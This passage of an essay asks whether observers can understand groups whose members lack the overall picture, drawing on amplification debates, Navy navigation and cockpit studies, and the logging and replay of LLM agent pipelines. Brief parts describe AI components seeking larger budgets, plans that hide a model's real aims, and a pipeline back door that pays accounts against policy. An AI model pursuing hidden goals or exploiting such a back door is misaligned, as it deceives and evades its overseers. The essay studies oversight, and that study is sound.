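Eliezer Yudkowsky raised an objection to iterated amplification related to Wentworth's, but earlier, in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). In conversation, Christiano had described people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, and none of whom has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules so well that the room as a whole can hold a conversation in Chinese.

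Searle used the Chinese room to ask whether a machine can understand anything, and Yudkowsky used it to ask who is in control. If the room understands Chinese and the person inside does not, the person cannot use the room to order the food they like. Similarly, a group of good people could operate the parts of a machine that was doing something terrible. Even if they were free to break the rules whenever they saw something wrong, they would not know when to.

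Yudkowsky asked how a system of such workers could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. Each worker starts out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra in their one day. He could not see how they would invent the method unless they were, in effect, running the program of a more intelligent system that none of them understood.

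Christiano largely agreed that the difficulties were real and that well-meaning workers could end up carrying out a harmful process, and had never claimed that safe parts make a system safe. In Christiano's view, a system becomes misaligned because something in it is optimising for the wrong thing. Christiano hoped to start with weak agents that do no such optimising, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it, and repeat. Christiano proposed experiments to settle whether hard thinking can be split up this way.

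In the comments, the argument turned to how small the pieces could be. One commenter found it plausible that large teams of scientists with a week each could safely make any kind of intellectual progress that people can make. But the commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one scientist with a week, unless they became "human transistors". A newcomer can learn what others have found and add to it in a week, but not in ten minutes, so the knowledge would have to be split into fragments, with no one person knowing all of them. Christiano thought groups could often manage with fragments. For example, if a theory says that reality is the only thing satisfying two conditions, one person could keep track of the first condition and another of the second.

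Christiano expected that within one to two years there would be good demonstrations of people breaking up tasks like Yudkowsky's without acting as transistors. When someone asked two years later, Christiano said they had not appeared. Progress on easier questions had been reasonable but much slower than Christiano had hoped. This is weak evidence against the idea, because such experiments with people are slow and expensive, but its supporters still have the burden of proof.

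Yudkowsky objects that the members of a system cannot steer what they do not understand. This leaves open whether an outsider with all the records could understand the system. One reader compared the bureaucracy to ordinary companies, which often behave badly but not usually in wildly unintended ways, and suggested that this is because their executives have a rough picture of the whole company. The invoice pipeline has no equivalent of an executive. A developer could add a summary of what the groups of calls are doing, but somebody would have to check that it was true.

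### Drexler's bounded roles

The parts can be large in Eric Drexler's proposal. *The Open Agency Model* considers large projects such as building a factory. Some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets, deadlines and independent monitoring. In the follow-up, *Role Architectures* (2023), people make the choices with the help of AI evaluations and explanations. The roles are separate, but the same large model could fill all of them, because "division of labor does not imply division of competence".

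This makes the parts less readable than Ought wanted, since each role may contain a lot of hidden reasoning. But each role has a job that a person can recognise, like the modules of a chip, and the plan has to pass between parts in a form the next one can act on. Drexler thinks people will often be able to interpret the plan too, with caveats, and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

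Drexler also expects models to make serious mistakes, and wants no single proposal, evaluation or action to have high stakes. A system should start each task afresh, and anything it stores should be in a form that people can audit, although this may make the system less capable. When Drexler wrote, most language models already started each task afresh. Many agents now have memory and tools, so a developer who wants this protection has to impose it.

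A commenter objected that Drexler's way of combining agents would not keep the whole aligned even if each part mostly was, because there would be strong pressure to win a larger budget. Another replied that the parts check one another, and that any part that gave a deceptive answer would leave a record for people to find. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, was more pessimistic. He expected narrow services to be unable to do the hardest work. If one service is capable enough to do it, the whole alignment problem is inside that service, and its readable plan is reassuring only if it describes what the model is actually trying to do.

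## How did a ship's crew find a method that none of its members had planned?

Yudkowsky's workers, who carry out a calculation that none of them understands, are imaginary. In the 1980s Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and anthropologist, studied real groups with a milder version of the same problem, the navigation teams on US Navy ships. On one ship, equipment failed and the team had to find a new way to divide their work while the ship was entering a harbour. According to Hutchins, they were using the new method before any of them could have described it.

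Hutchins originally went to sea to study how a Navy crew ran its ship's steam engines, as he recounts in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). In November 1980, after most of a week below the waterline, he went up to the bridge for the last few hours and counted 61 engine and helm commands in the 75 minutes before the engines stopped. The engineers had to act on the engine commands without seeing the harbour. One chief boiler technician, with 21 years on Navy ships, told him that he had never been on deck when a ship arrived in port or left it.

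Hutchins began studying navigation in 1984, as a civilian scientist at a Navy laboratory. He meant to find out how individuals think at work, but after his first period at sea he decided to study the whole team. This approach is central to distributed cognition, whose researchers follow information through a team much as they might follow it through a computer. Hutchins argued that a group can have abilities and weaknesses that nobody could predict from knowing its members individually. Much of his evidence comes from audio recordings of crews at work, including the crew of a helicopter carrier he gives the pseudonym *Palau*.

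### From a landmark to a line on the chart

On the open sea, one person can usually navigate a ship. Near land, where the ship has less room and time, a team takes over. In his part of *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, Charles Bazerman describes a team of up to ten people on the *Palau* who worked out the ship's position about every three minutes.

Suppose that a tower stands on the shore, almost due east of the ship. Navigators measure directions in degrees clockwise from north, so due east is 090 and the tower might be at 084. This direction is the tower's bearing. Hutchins would say that the bearing passes through a series of *representational states*, which are the forms that a piece of information takes as it moves through the system:

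| Step | Who does it | Representational state |
|---|---|---|
| Sight the tower through a telescopic sight, the alidade | An observer on one side of the ship | A line of sight |
| Read the scale in the sight | The same observer | The number 084 |
| Report it over the intercom | The same observer | Three spoken digits |
| Write it down and repeat it aloud | The recorder, on the bridge | A log entry, then speech again |
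| Set the angle on a protractor-like tool | The plotter | The position of the tool |
| Draw the bearing | The plotter | A line through the tower on the chart |

The ship is somewhere along this line. A line from a second landmark crosses the first at a single point, which is enough to give a position. The team always takes a third, and the three lines form a small triangle, called a fix, around or near the ship. Shalizi explains in *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a critical review of the book, that the crew then estimate where the ship will be at the next fix by extending its course at its planned speed. Meanwhile, another member of the team measures the depth of the water, and others compare the fix with radar and other instruments.

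The number 084 stays the same from the sight to the chart, but different people use it differently. The observer has to find the right tower, read the scale at the right moment and report without talking over anyone else, but can do all this without thinking of 084 as a direction. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction and combine it with two others. Even the navigator, who understands the whole process, works mainly from the chart and the logs. Bazerman concludes that nobody is aware of everything going on at any one moment.

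A ship's crew relies on some thinking that was done long before the ship sailed. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 chapter by Hutchins, describes the three-minute rule for finding a ship's speed. The navigator takes the distance in yards that the ship covers in three minutes and divides it by 100, so a ship that moves 1,000 yards between two fixes is doing about 10 knots. The rule works because one knot is a nautical mile, or about 2,025 yards, per hour. Three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so a ship doing one knot covers about 101 yards between fixes. A sailor can use the rule for years without knowing this. Anyone can read the sailor's working, but the reason it gives the right answer lies in the choice of units and the timing of the fixes.

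### Three bearings without a gyrocompass

An engineering breakdown disabled the *Palau*'s gyrocompass while the ship was entering harbour. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, used the crew's response to question the usual idea that people organise work by planning it.

A gyrocompass uses a spinning wheel to find true north, the direction of the North Pole. It had supplied the scale that the observers read, so they could report true bearings directly. Without it, they could measure only the relative bearing, the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark. That angle changes whenever the ship turns, so the plotter now had to know which way the ship was pointing to draw a line from it.

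The ship still had a magnetic compass, but a magnetic compass needs two corrections. The ship's own steel pulls the needle slightly to one side, by an amount that depends on the ship's heading. Navigators call this deviation, and look it up in a table. Magnetic north also differs from true north, by an amount that depends on where the ship is. This is variation, and it appears on the chart. To get each true bearing, someone had to work out

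true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

with corrections to the east counted as positive and corrections to the west as negative. If the total reaches 360, subtracting 360 gives the bearing.

Suppose the magnetic compass gives a heading of 030, the deviation is 2° east and the variation is 14° east. The observers report bearings from the bow of 038 for the tower, 102 for a pier and 335 for a headland.

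| Landmark | Adding everything each time | Using a shared subtotal |
|---|---|---|
| Tower | 38 + 30 + 2 + 14 = 84 | 38 + 46 = 84 |
| Pier | 102 + 30 + 2 + 14 = 148 | 102 + 46 = 148 |
| Headland | 335 + 30 + 2 + 14 = 381, so 021 | 335 + 46 = 381, so 021 |

Each row takes three additions in the middle column, so the whole fix takes nine. But the last three terms, which add up to the ship's true heading, are the same for every landmark. Anyone who works out 30 + 2 + 14 = 46 once, which takes two additions, needs only one more for each landmark, or five in total. At one fix every three minutes, this cuts the work from 180 additions an hour to 100.

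Someone can also prepare the subtotal while the observers are still finding their landmarks, which leaves only one addition to do between hearing a bearing and plotting it. The subtotal makes the work easier to share too. One person can handle the heading and its corrections while another handles the bearings, and they need to exchange only one number per fix. If they split up the middle column instead, they would have to pass a partial total back and forth for every landmark.

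But a ship in a harbour keeps turning, so the subtotal is valid only for the heading at which someone read the compass. If the ship turns five degrees between that reading and the sighting of the tower, the bearing will be five degrees out, even if every addition is correct. So the crew had to coordinate when they took readings as well as who did the sums.

### Settling on an arrangement

The crew had to find an order for the arithmetic and divide it among themselves while continuing to produce position fixes. Hutchins describes a "rather chaotic search" through different calculations and divisions of labour before the team settled into a stable arrangement. He thought it was just the sort of solution people would hope a designer could come up with.

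Hutchins found that conscious reflection explained some parts of the crew's response but not others. In particular, it did not explain how the crew came to share the mental work, which he traced to individuals each adjusting to what looked like the demands of their own job.

The following sequence, also invented, uses the numbers above to show how this could happen. The plotter starts by doing all nine additions and falls behind. The recorder, who has the deviation table, tries to help by reading out the compass heading with the deviation already added, which gives 32. The plotter adds 14 for the variation to get 46, then adds the bearing. When the second bearing comes in, 46 is still on the plotter's scrap paper, so the plotter reuses it. After a few fixes, the recorder has heard the plotter add the same 14 every time and starts to include it. The recorder now supplies 46, and the plotter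 adds each bearing to it.

Each of these changes saved somebody a little trouble at the time. Neither person had to realise that the terms of a sum can be regrouped, or compare nine additions with five. Yet together the changes produced the efficient method, with the work split sensibly between two people.

Hutchins argued that the solution was "clearly discovered by the organization itself" before any of the participants discovered it. In other words, the crew members were following the pattern before any of them had it in mind. He allowed that they may have formed a picture of the solution once it existed, and so learned it. Bazerman adds that the improvised procedures soon became a new routine.

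If the crew had agreed on the arrangement before using it, this would be an ordinary example of planning under pressure. A recording can help settle the order of events, because it preserves what people said, which numbers they passed to each other, and when. It is weaker evidence of what they noticed. A plotter might see that a subtotal would save work and start using it without saying so, since people rarely stop to explain arithmetic in an emergency. That would still be a discovery by one person. The claim that no member had the whole arrangement in mind is therefore better supported than the claim that no member had understood any part of it.

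### What each member could see and know

People can adjust to one another more easily when they can see more of one another's work. Hutchins used the term *horizon of observation* for the part of the team's activity that a member can see or hear. An intercom connected the observers on the sides of the ship to the rest of the team. The recorder and the plotter worked close together, and the plotter heard each bearing as the recorder repeated it. The boiler technician who had never been on deck for an arrival had a very narrow horizon, at least for navigation.

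People on these ships could understand the work they saw their colleagues doing because their knowledge overlapped a good deal. Novices began with the simplest jobs, gathering readings, and moved on to recording and plotting as they became more skilled, so their careers followed the same path as the data. A plotter who received an odd bearing had usually taken bearings in the past and knew how an observer might have misread the scale.

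According to AcaWiki's summary, Hutchins saw this overlap as the main reason a navigation team can keep working when one part of it fails. The summary also describes a real division of labour that looked very little like the official one, because people often helped with each other's tasks. The *Palau*'s crew were therefore much better placed to reorganise than Yudkowsky's workers, who have one day each and no experience of anyone else's role.

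### How crews caught their errors

Seifert and Hutchins (1989), in *Learning from Error*, studied what happened when members of these teams made mistakes. They watched crews on several ships during real operations, took notes, and made long audio recordings on two ships and video recordings with sound on another. All the teams navigated satisfactorily, but the researchers found surprisingly high rates of error. They reported that the teams detected and corrected "virtually all" of the errors before they could affect the final result, so someone who saw only the finished position fixes would not have suspected many mistakes.

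The paper gives no counts, so it is hard to say how high the rates were, or how close "virtually all" is to all. The figure probably also makes the crew look better than it was, because errors that neither the crew nor the researchers noticed would not have been counted. But the general finding is plausible, and Seifert and Hutchins describe in some detail how the corrections happened.

To catch a mistake, a person must have access to it or to some sign of it, know enough about the process or its likely result to see that something is wrong, and be paying attention. People with different jobs also notice different things because they are thinking about different things. An observer who treats a bearing as three digits on a scale may pass on a number that points inland when the landmark is out to sea. The plotter is much more likely to notice the error, because the plotter has to use the number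 as a direction.

The third line on the chart also helps reveal errors. Two lines nearly always cross, even if one is badly wrong, so two bearings alone provide no check. With three, an error usually makes the triangle larger. For example, if the recorder writes 094 instead of 084 for a tower one nautical mile away, the line misses the ship's true position by about 1,050 feet. The plotter will see a large triangle but can't tell from its size alone which bearing is wrong.

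The shared subtotal makes this check a little weaker. If someone forgets the 14° of variation, all three bearings are wrong by the same amount. The triangle usually still grows. But the angles between the landmarks do not change (the tower and the pier remain 64° apart), so if the ship and all three landmarks happen to lie on a single circle, the three lines will still meet at one point, in the wrong place. A crew that relied only on the triangle would have no reason to doubt this fix. They would need to check the water depth or the radar to discover the error.

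People also caught errors because they were watching the people around them. In one case, a ship was directly west of its harbour at noon, and someone asked a novice how far west it could go and still be back by 16:00. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of these lengths on the chart, starting from the harbour entrance. A more experienced sailor saw the marks and objected that the ship would not get back in time if it went as far as the last one.

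Seifert and Hutchins explain how an expert could tell what the novice had misunderstood. The correct method is to find how long the ship needs to return from where it is now, subtract that from four hours, and spend half of the remainder going further west. If the harbour was an hour away, three hours would be left, so the ship could continue west for an hour and a half and then turn round. The novice had instead measured how far the ship could travel in four hours, without allowing for the distance it had already covered. An expert might recognise that the novice had started with the more familiar problem of finding the ship's distance from a given place, and did not know how to get from that to the course. The marks on the chart made it possible to see what the mistake was, whereas an answer given only in miles would have shown just that something was wrong.

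Some ships gave one qualified navigator the job of evaluator. The evaluator took no part in the calculations, but watched how the others did them and judged whether the result fitted the world outside. Of the roles in these studies, this came closest to an observer with a view of the whole. But the team lost a capable worker, and an evaluator who checked the result at the end often caught mistakes later than a colleague could have during the work. Seifert and Hutchins could not say which arrangement was better overall, because they had no way to quantify the trade-off.

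A wider view has drawbacks for the other members too. When people work where others can see and hear them, someone is more likely to spot a mistake, but there are also more distractions. A heavy workload makes people err more often and leaves them less attention for their colleagues' errors. A compass display that showed the full circle instead of a small part of it might encourage observers to think about direction and catch more of their own implausible readings. But an observer who expects a particular reading may see it on the scale, so there is some value in having someone report the number without an opinion about what it should be.

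### How far the evidence goes

The *Palau* case is one incident involving one crew. Shalizi complains that Hutchins tested his ideas on a single task and a couple of ships, inside an organisation that people have been designing and redesigning for centuries. That design survived the emergency, and the crew still had their ranks, log, charts and a formula for what to add. They found a good way to divide up a calculation whose correct answer was already fixed, but they did not invent a new goal or even a new kind of navigation.

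The problem was also well suited to local adjustment. In the invented sequence above, every small change immediately makes somebody's work easier. A group may have more trouble finding a method that helps only when several people change at once, since the first person to change would gain nothing. One successful case can't show how often groups find good arrangements without planning them, or how often they settle into bad ones.

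Shalizi's more basic objection is that Hutchins never showed that the team had any thoughts of its own. Shalizi sees the chart as a tool for the quartermaster in charge of the watch, not part of the ship's mind, and it seems to Shalizi that every piece of information in the book could be assigned to a particular person. Shalizi contrasts this with a brain, where it makes no sense to look for an idea in one neuron. If Shalizi is right, standard cognitive science could treat the team as several ordinary problem-solvers working in an unusual setting.

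This is a serious objection to Hutchins's larger ambition to reform cognitive science, but it weakens his account of the breakdown less. Even if individuals hold all the information and make all the adjustments, the overall pattern can still be one that none of them planned. If Shalizi is right, the case is somewhat encouraging for anyone who wants to understand such a group, because every piece of the calculation was in someone's head, voice or handwriting, where an investigator could in principle look for it.

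The investigator might not find it, however. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, an analysis of the same kind of crew, points out that the ship kept no explicit record of who did which task. The bearings in the log can be matched to people through their official roles, but when roles become fluid, only the crew know who did what. Many readings also disappear when new ones replace them on the dials, and the most lasting record is the position on the chart. So after the gyrocompass failed, the ship's papers might have contained the bearings and fixes but very little about how the team had divided the additions.

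Hutchins could study that division because he had recordings, years of experience as a navigator, and time to go through the incident afterwards. He was able to reconstruct the process even though the crew's own view of it was limited. But the case does not show whether an observer with poorer records or less knowledge of the work could have done the same, or whether anyone could have done it quickly enough to step in while the ship was still moving.

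## Can an outside observer follow what a group's members cannot?

An observer can see a group at work more clearly in an airliner coming in to land than on the *Palau*, because crews follow nearly the same procedure on every flight and most of what they need to know is displayed in one small room. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins studied how two pilots keep track of a few speeds and concluded that the cockpit as a whole remembers them.

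### The speed card and the dials

A wing shaped for cruising cannot hold an airliner up at landing speed, so as the plane slows, the crew extend slats from the front of the wing and flaps from the back to enlarge it and give it more lift. Each slat and flap setting has a minimum speed, below which the plane comes dangerously close to a stall, where the wing no longer produces enough lift. But the crew should not extend the slats and flaps much too early, because fast air strains them. So the crew need to know the minimum speeds quite precisely, and these depend on the plane's weight.

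The plane in the study is the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. One pilot flies it while the other handles the radio, the checklists and the aircraft's systems. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when both still have time to spare, the second pilot reads the plane's weight from a display. In Hutchins's example it is 121,600 pounds. A booklet has a card for every 2,000 pounds or so, and the pilot opens it at the card for 122,000 and puts it where both of them can see it. The pilot reads the speeds aloud, and the one who is flying repeats them. Each pilot then slides four markers around the edge of their own airspeed dial:

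| Marker (knots) | Minimum or landing speed for | As the needle nears the marker |
|---|---|---|
| 227 | Slats and flaps in | Extend the slats |
| 177 | Slats out, flaps in | Extend the flaps to 11° or 15° |
| 152 | Slats out, flaps at 15° | Extend the flaps to 28° or 40° |
| 128 | Slats out, flaps at 40° | Land at about this speed |

Later, when the needle gets close to a marker, the flying pilot calls out the next setting, and the other pilot moves a handle to the matching label. They have to remember what each marker means, but both could forget all four speeds and still change the wing's shape at the right moments.

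With such markers, a pilot only has to see whether two things are close together, which is easier than recalling a number and comparing it with the dial. Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the markers a memory aid, as people usually do, because they do nothing to improve the pilot's memory. When he says that the cockpit remembers, he means that the crew put information into it that stays there and guides what they do 10 or 15 minutes later.

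The information also exists in several places at once, so the pilots can check one against another. Before landing, they compare the two dials with each other and with the card, which would catch a mistake in setting one marker. But if the second pilot had opened the booklet to the wrong card, both dials would still match the card and each other. The crew could discover that mistake by comparing the weight on the card with the weight display, which is a few inches above where the card normally sits.

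### What an observer can and cannot see

Hutchins suggested that a group may, in some respects, be much easier to study than an individual mind. To explain one person's memory, a psychologist has to infer what is going on inside the head, but a researcher in a cockpit can see the weight display, the card and the dials, and hear what the pilots say. Hutchins could therefore describe how the speeds travel from the booklet to the wing without saying anything about the pilots' thoughts.

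He could say much less about the pilots' thoughts. A pilot might read and set one speed at a time, or hold several in mind and then set them all, and the markers would end up in the same places either way. He also couldn't tell how well, or for how long, the pilots themselves remembered the speeds.

A cockpit provides another example of a visible record that doesn't show the method behind it. During the final approach, the second pilot has to speak up if the speed is more than five knots from its target. An orange marker inside the dial, called the salmon bug, shows the target. The pilot could read the speed and calculate the difference from the target. But the base of the marker is about ten knots wide, so the pilot can instead check whether the needle points to any part of it. For a target of 132 knots, the marker covers roughly 127 to 137. An observer with only the dial readings and a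 recording of the pilots' voices could not tell which method the pilot had used.

Nobody designed the marker for this purpose. The engineer who wrote the specifications for the dial in two Boeing airliners told Hutchins that the specifications did not state the width of the marker's base. In the drawings, the base just fits between two large ticks on the scale, so that the marker is easy to find but never hides more than one tick.

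Designers can therefore understand an instrument fully without knowing how people use it. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) describe in *Distributed Cognition* how manufacturers inadvertently removed features that pilots relied on when they replaced the round dial with a digital strip of numbers. The Boeing 737-700 cockpit later went back to a picture of the old dial. Hollan and colleagues conclude that an observer needs real expertise in the work. Hutchins had a commercial pilot's certificate, had taken airline training courses, and had watched crews on more than 100 flights.

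The cockpit paper gives what Hutchins calls a somewhat stylised account, rather than a record of any of those flights. He based it on an airline's manual and drew on his observations, because he thought real examples would swamp readers in technical detail. Everyone does the right thing on the approach it describes. Hutchins never saw a crew fail to set the speeds on any of his flights, although he notes that crews do sometimes miss such steps. The paper is good evidence that an expert can follow a routine whose intermediate steps are visible, but it provides little evidence about whether an observer could follow a confused group.

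### The plots that would not print

Rogers (1992), in *Ghosts in the Network*, studied engineers at a civil engineering firm who sent their drawings over a computer network to a shared plotter, a large printer for plans. A drawing went from an engineer's machine to a workstation called R5, then to a more powerful one called R7, and finally to the plotter downstairs. Files sometimes got stuck on the way.

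One morning Mark, a drafter, spent half an hour resending drawings that never printed. Each time, a status display showed that the file had "arrived" at R7, which should have meant it was printing, but he went downstairs and found nothing. He decided the machines were not communicating properly and wanted to restart R5. Gary, a designer, objected that this would interrupt everyone connected to it.

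When Phil, the project manager, came in, Mark told him that the plotter was not working but not what he thought was wrong. Phil took over and started again from the beginning, with Mark and another drafter, Kate, going downstairs to check for prints. Over the next hour, Mark and Phil kept moving in and out of agreement without noticing:

| What had happened | Mark's explanation | Phil's explanation |
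|---|---|---|
| Phil began resending files | A bad connection between machines | Perhaps someone had walked off with the prints |
| Mark mentioned similar trouble the previous Saturday | A bad connection | A bad connection |
| Phil had restarted R5 four times | Possibly that the restarts had fixed the connection | A fault in the drawing files |
| Kate asked Mark which file he was sending | A fault in the files, after Phil reprimanded him | A fault in the files |

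Phil had only muttered his third explanation to himself. Kate somehow picked it up and rebuilt her file, which took much longer than resending it. Mark kept sending his old file for about 20 minutes. During that time, Kate told him that Phil suspected "a lot of bad elements in that file", but Rogers thinks Mark may have taken this to apply only to her drawing.

The rebuilt files did not print either. The display now showed them as queuing, and Phil concluded that the blockage had moved to R7. He persuaded a system manager to restart that machine, and the drawings soon began to print. Nobody said what the cause had been. Phil had the same problem the next day, and this time Mark asked him whether he had rebuilt the file. Sorting it out took another couple of hours.

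Rogers understood the group's confusion better than any of its members did. She had been in the room, had asked Mark for his explanation while he still believed it, and could check a transcript to see who had told whom. But parts of her account are guesses about what people were thinking. She also does not say why the plots failed, and she could not have learned this from the transcript. By the time R7 restarted, the engineers had also rebuilt the files and restarted R5 several times, so the success does not show which change mattered, and someone would have had to make the changes one at a time to find out.

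The network's records would have misled an observer who trusted them, because they showed that the files had arrived. The engineers discovered the discrepancy only because somebody could walk downstairs and look at the plotter.

### Does the group think, or only its members?

Some philosophers think that talk of a cockpit remembering, or of a group coming to believe something, only redescribes what individuals do. Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, argues that we should accept group mental states only if we need them to explain something. Suppose people say that Microsoft hired Sally because it intends to develop a new operating system. Committee members voted for her, someone sent her a letter, and someone else arranged her pay. Once we know what these people thought and did, and which documents they passed around, a further intention of Microsoft's adds nothing to the explanation.

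Rupert makes the same argument about animals looking for food. If 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, a single great tit divides its visits in about those proportions. A flock will often divide itself the same way, as if it had solved a problem together, but the distribution of a hundred great tits follows from adding up what each bird does.

The usual reply is that this reasoning would also rule out individual minds, because neurons can in principle explain everything a person does without beliefs or memories. Rupert answers that we have independent evidence for our own mental states, some of it from introspection. He also thinks that psychology finds patterns that would look disordered if described in terms of neurons, whereas group psychology only reuses the kinds of states found in individual psychology. He allows that future research could change this.

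Defenders of group cognition need not claim that a crew has a mind. In *Recognizing group cognition*, Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) set aside the general question of what counts as cognition and argue that groups can have particular capacities, such as memory. Ludwig replies in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that a group solving a problem requires only that several people bring about the result together, even if none of them could have done it alone.

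Rupert and Ludwig seem to have the stronger case on whether groups have minds of their own, but an observer can follow what a group does without settling that question. Rupert's explanation of what a group does still includes the physical things its members use and pass to one another, such as the speed card and the markers. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, separates the claim that a team carries out a computation from the much stronger claim that it is an agent. He sees no problem with tracing how information moves through a workplace if the aim is to understand that workplace.

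Blomberg also tentatively suggests that a group-level state might be one that plays a role in the whole system but that no member understands in that role. The invoice pipeline with the hidden back door has something of this kind. When call 2 returns "no", the word works as an order to pay the account regardless of the company's policy, although no call has the information to interpret it that way. The individual calls and the wiring still explain the payment completely, as Rupert would expect, but unlike the great tits' group behavior, the payment is not simply the sum of what the individual members do.

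### Pipelines as things to observe

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) applies Hutchins's approach directly to language models. It places an agent's intelligence partly in the model and partly in the memory stores, tools, protocols and monitoring around it. The surrounding software determines what goes into the model's context, what the system keeps for later and which actions need approval, somewhat as the card and the dials shape what pilots have to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes such designs as moving cognition from the model to the system, where people can inspect it, and counts this as an advantage.

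A pipeline is in one respect much easier to study than a cockpit, because a developer can store every word that passes between model calls. In a cockpit, spoken words are lost unless someone records them, and the crew's position, gestures and glances are hard to capture. If a call has no tools or memory, its context also contains all the information it has about the current task, whereas nobody could write down everything Phil knew about the network.

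Actual logs often fall short of this. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that an agent's instructions may come from a mix of the task, the surrounding software and the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent received. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems record individual model and tool calls well, but are less consistent in recording how one agent's work connects to another's, an agent's reasons, and what it had permission to do. Similarly, the *Palau*'s papers recorded the bearings but not how the crew divided up the arithmetic.

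A log can also be wrong about what a program did. Most of the systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed record events from inside the software that runs the agents. A few watch from outside, for example by monitoring the operating system, which is closer to checking directly what a program did. But an outside monitor usually has less information about which agent caused an event and why, and few systems combine the two kinds of record well.

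The other major advantage is that an observer can rerun a pipeline. They can restore the state before a particular step, change a single input and run the rest again with an exact copy of the same model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that does this. Hutchins could not repeat the gyrocompass failure to see whether the crew would settle on the same arrangement, and Rogers could not test what the engineers would have done from ten o'clock onward if one fact had been different.

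The copy may not behave exactly the same way, however. Models usually choose each token with some randomness, which developers control with a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always choose the most probable token. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that even then, online services give varying answers. In the lab's test, 1,000 replies to one prompt at temperature zero included 80 different texts, which first differed at the 103rd token. They differed because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic. When the lab used software that removed this effect, all 1,000 replies were identical.

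Such small differences can matter a great deal over a long run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of the same agent on one programming task, both at temperature zero. The agent's reasoning was identical in both runs for the first 93 tokens. After that, the agent used a different strategy in each run and got opposite results.

So an observer should first rerun the step several times without changing anything. If 3 of 20 of these reruns give a different answer, then getting 4 of 20 after changing the input is little evidence that the change had an effect. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) makes these baseline reruns a rule, and adds that exact replay works only on the same hardware and software versions. Developers who run a model on their own machine can often get exact replay. Those who rent one through an online service may only be able to compare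 how often the answer changes, though even that can't be done with a ship's crew.

Groups of people are easier to follow than groups of model calls, because an observer usually understands individual people fairly well. Rogers could ask Mark what he thought, and could make sense of his behaviour by supposing that he had misheard or felt embarrassed. Rupert's case for explaining groups through individuals draws on how well this everyday psychology works, but it is less reliable for model calls. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the vocabulary we use for human thinking fits models only imperfectly, and models represent more than they use or report and sometimes describe their own computations wrongly. An observer who asks a call to explain what it did therefore has less reason to believe the answer than if a person had given it. The evidence about what happens inside models also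 comes almost entirely from studying them alone rather than as parts of larger systems.

Human teams are also easier to follow because they work more slowly and produce less material. The pilots handle four speeds over about half an hour, and Rogers could follow the engineers' whole morning in real time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the record of one long agent task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. That is about 75,000 words, or five hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Some of the runs that Kirgis and colleagues discuss contain thousands of actions and millions of tokens, and a person would need around 50 hours to read each million.

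Observers therefore need shortcuts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests first counting things like the messages in each run and searching for fixed phrases like "permission denied". Other language models can then check the records for particular kinds of behaviour.

Outside review of an agent's full records can work well. Kirgis and colleagues examined a test in which an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative. They picked out tasks that nearly every agent failed, gave the full records to two language models, and checked the models' judgements by hand. Half of the 50 tasks turned out to be faulty, which the scores alone had not shown. Some, for example, had errors in the database or instructions that contradicted the official answer. Without the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that agents completed on all of five attempts rose from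 20.8% to 40.0%. But each run had only one agent talking to a simulated customer, which is much simpler to follow than a group.

An observer who uses models as readers also adds an opaque member to their own team. Kirgis and colleagues accept that each checker could then need another checker, without end. They answer that looking for a specific behaviour in a record is much easier than carrying out the task, and that people can test the reader on cases they have labelled themselves. This is reasonable when the observer knows what to look for. In Rogers's transcript, a search for repeated actions would have found Mark resending his file, but the important fact was that he and Phil no longer agreed about what was wrong, which neither of them ever said.

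## Can a group reach a conclusion that its members do not hold?

In Rogers's plotter room, Mark and Phil disagreed about the fault without realising it, but somebody still believed each explanation. A group can also reach a conclusion that most or even all of its members reject, sometimes just by voting.

### Three calls take a vote

Suppose a reviewer wants to include a study only if it assigned patients to treatments at random and gave one arm a placebo. To guard against mistakes, the pipeline puts both questions to three separate model calls:

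| | Randomised? | Placebo arm? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Call 2 | yes | no | no |
| Call 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

The majority row is inconsistent even though each call is consistent. The code includes the study if it counts the votes on each question and then combines the results, but leaves it out if it counts each call's overall verdict.

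List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. Three judges might have to decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it, which together determine whether the defendant is liable. List and Pettit call counting votes on the first two questions the premise-driven approach, and counting votes on liability itself the conclusion-driven approach.

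In another of their examples, the three employees who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these points, so every point has two votes out of three. The premise-driven approach therefore commits the company to a sacrifice that all three employees oppose.

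List and Pettit proved that no procedure for combining members' judgments can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it must accept any consistent judgments from the members, weight every member equally, and decide every proposition by the same rule.

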